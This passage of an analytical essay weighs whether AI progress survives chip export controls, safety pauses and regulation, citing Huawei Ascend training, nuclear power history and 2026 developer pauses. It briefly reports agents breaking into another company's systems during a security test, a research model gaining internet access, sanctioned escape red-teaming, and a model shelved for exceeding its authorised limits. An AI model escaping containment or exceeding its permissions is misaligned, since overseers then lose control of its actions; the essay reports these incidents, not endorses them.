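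China Telecom's engineers changed the model to suit the chip. The 910C is good at multiplying matrices but relatively weak at other arithmetic and at reading memory. A deep network spends more time on the steps between multiplications, so they chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. This is a small-scale example of Hooker's hardware lottery. *PanguMotion* (2026), a study of traffic prediction, made a similar change, replacing types of attention that needed a GPU with standard ones that ran on Ascend.

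These training runs were small by frontier standards. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. TeleChat3's largest model has 4.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 4 × 10^23 operations, a little more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. If the newer model was trained on the same number of tokens, it needed about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, a small fraction of the more than 10^26 used in today's largest runs. China Telecom says it is now training models with over a trillion parameters.

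Alibaba's chief executive said on 19 November that the company was training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* and IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Nobody outside Alibaba has confirmed this. The company also calls its newest chip the most powerful in China but has not given a figure for its computing speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026).

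Chinese companies have partly made up for weaker chips by using more of them. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", groups of closely connected 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a 384-chip Huawei system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used nearly four times the electricity.

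Changing hardware can also require rewriting software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that a popular program for running LLMs needs a separate version for Ascend chips, which replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features.

Even this substitution was incomplete. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in 2025, it found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese engineers also knew what to build, because an Ascend chip does much the same job as an Nvidia chip. Engineers building an optical or analogue replacement would have no such example to follow.

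China took about four years to reach the point of pretraining mid-sized models on Huawei chips, even with strong demand, government pressure, a known target and access to some foreign parts. Huawei said it would need about a year after releasing its 2026 training chip to match what Nvidia was already selling. This supports the view that progress eventually recovers after forced substitution, but it is poor evidence that progress recovers within months. China Telecom has also not compared its training costs with those on Nvidia chips.

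DeepSeek could provide a better test. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train a model on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia after repeated technical problems. It now plans to train V5 on Ascend, according to unnamed industry sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If V5 improves on V4 about as much as V4 improved on V3, and takes no longer to arrive, the change of chips will have done little to slow DeepSeek's progress by then.

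## Safety pauses, law and state policy as limits on what demand can do

Export controls slowed Chinese developers even though their customers still wanted AI. A government can also slow its own country's companies, and a company can choose to slow down. Even if all five premises behind the persistence claim hold, progress could slow if someone with the power to stop a training run does so.

### Nuclear power

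Much of the decline of nuclear power in the United States had causes other than regulation, though people often cite it as a technology that regulation stopped. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but they never finished any of the ones they ordered over the next five years. Orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Growth in electricity use had fallen from about 7% a year to less than half that, interest rates had risen, and reactors kept costing more than planned.

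New safety rules added to the cost of building nuclear reactors because they sometimes forced builders to redo finished work. But in a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to expenses other than the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers.

Austria is a clearer case of a political decision. In November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected nuclear power, and the finished reactor at Zwentendorf never ran. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 under a policy it adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In both countries, people still wanted electricity and the plants could have supplied it.

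These decisions didn't stop nuclear power elsewhere, and China is now building nearly half of the world's new reactors. American nuclear output also tripled between 1980 and 2000 because utilities completed older orders and ran their plants for more of the year. If a law blocked new frontier models, use of the existing ones could likewise keep growing for years.

### What developers held back in 2026

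In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training or releases that year, though not always because of an incident.

| Developer | What it held back | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | About four months |
| OpenAI | Some RL training of its latest models | Announced on 18 August | Two weeks |
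| Anthropic | RL in higher-risk environments | Announced on 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI moved resources to safety work in August, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended higher-risk training.

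OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in the systems earlier in the year, had not verified the company's fixes. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

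Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during those 11 days. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

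OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, which press reports blamed on GPT-6.2's mixed reception. The model was on sale for only the last two weeks of that period, so the lack of a new flagship in October may explain more of the flat revenue. If so, OpenAI's caution cost it sales just as it was trying to raise money.

Anthropic announced its pretraining delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect its weights from theft. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens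 of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic's October share filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages anyway. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

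Even a complete six-week halt would have a modest effect. If a developer's time horizon normally doubles every four months, the halt leaves it about 21% shorter than it would have been, and growth then resumes at the same rate. An 11-day halt leaves it about 6% shorter.

### Waiting while rivals continue

Competition makes it costly for one company to pause alone. If a lead is worth $1 billion a month, as in the earlier example, the leader could lose about $1.5 billion by pausing for six weeks while its rivals continue, but it would stay ahead if they all paused.

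In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In November Anthropic chose to delay pretraining by six weeks even though, by Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would do the company serious harm.

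A developer can also withhold a model from customers and keep using it for research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would lose sales but might not progress more slowly.

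Anthropic has also started to limit its internal use of new models. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable, as Parekh explains in *AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A wait after every model could slow progress for as long as the rule lasts, whereas a single pause only delays it. Suppose a developer takes T days to get from one model to the next and makes no progress during an added wait of w days. Then

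new rate of progress = old rate × T / (T + w)

If T is 120 days, a 14-day wait slows progress by about 10%, and a 90-day wait slows it by about 43%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

### Agreements and laws

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should coordinate so that none would lose its commercial position by being cautious. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and the United States to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk replied, "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*,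 neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

Competition law limits voluntary coordination because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Evaluators could at least help a company confirm that its rivals were also waiting. But thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

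On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a series of talks, with another exchange due by November. Amodei (2026) welcomed both steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, but neither requires anyone to train models more slowly.

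That essay goes further and outlines a federal law that would let authorities block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety improves too. The law would also have to cover companies that prefer not to wait, which voluntary promises can't do.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day, calling for limits on how far AI can surpass people and for developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. It argued that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind rivals, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

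OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could be a weak basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The limit would therefore depend heavily on the other evaluations OpenAI proposes.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for slower development. A rule that slowed every developer equally could help the leader stay ahead.

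Competition between countries is harder to deal with. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a one-year American pause could erase that lead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If Chinese developers learn partly by imitating American models, an American pause would slow them too.

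### Governments as buyers

National rivalry can also keep research going when ordinary customers won't pay for it. The American government bought the entire output of integrated circuits in 1962, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, according to the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry. The chips were then too expensive for nearly everyone else, but by 1968 the average price had fallen from $50 to a little over $2, and private buyers took most of the supply.

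A government could do the same for a successor to LLMs. It could fund laboratories directly or promise to buy computing capacity, without needing to earn the money back. If the method were useful for defence, the risk of a rival developing it first could be reason enough to pay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* already describes countries as having a growing stake in advanced AI, apart from its commercial uses.

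Replacing private AI investment would still be expensive for a government. NASA's spending peaked at about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, during the race to the Moon. The same share today would be roughly $300 billion a year, less than half of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026. A government could fund a serious search for new methods with far less than that, but it would struggle to keep computing capacity growing at its present rate.

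Political support can also end quickly. NASA's share of the federal budget had fallen to about 1% by 1975, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Governments cut AI research in the 1970s and 1980s after disappointing results. They are probably more likely to rescue AI when they fear falling behind than when every country's models have stopped improving.

### Whether the pauses count against the claim

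The persistence claim can mean that demand is strong enough to pay for continued progress, or it can be a forecast that progress will continue. A legal ban could easily make the forecast wrong, but it wouldn't refute the claim about demand, since companies might resume training as soon as the ban ended. Forecasts that extend past trends therefore need to allow for the chance that governments or developers will decide to interrupt progress.

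The 2026 pauses are only weak evidence against the forecast. OpenAI resumed training within weeks and released a better model that autumn. Developers gave up some sales and progress for safety, but they kept their staff and computers, and no law required them to stop.

A pause of years would disrupt progress far more than a short one. Amodei hopes that slower development could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If time horizons would otherwise have doubled every four months, a two-year halt would leave them at 1/64 of the length they would have reached. Developers might recover some of that loss afterwards, because the supply of AI computing would have grown about elevenfold during the halt if it had kept to its recent rate. But investors who expected a long halt would have much less reason to buy chips, and by the time training was legal again, the money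 and some of the researchers might have gone elsewhere.
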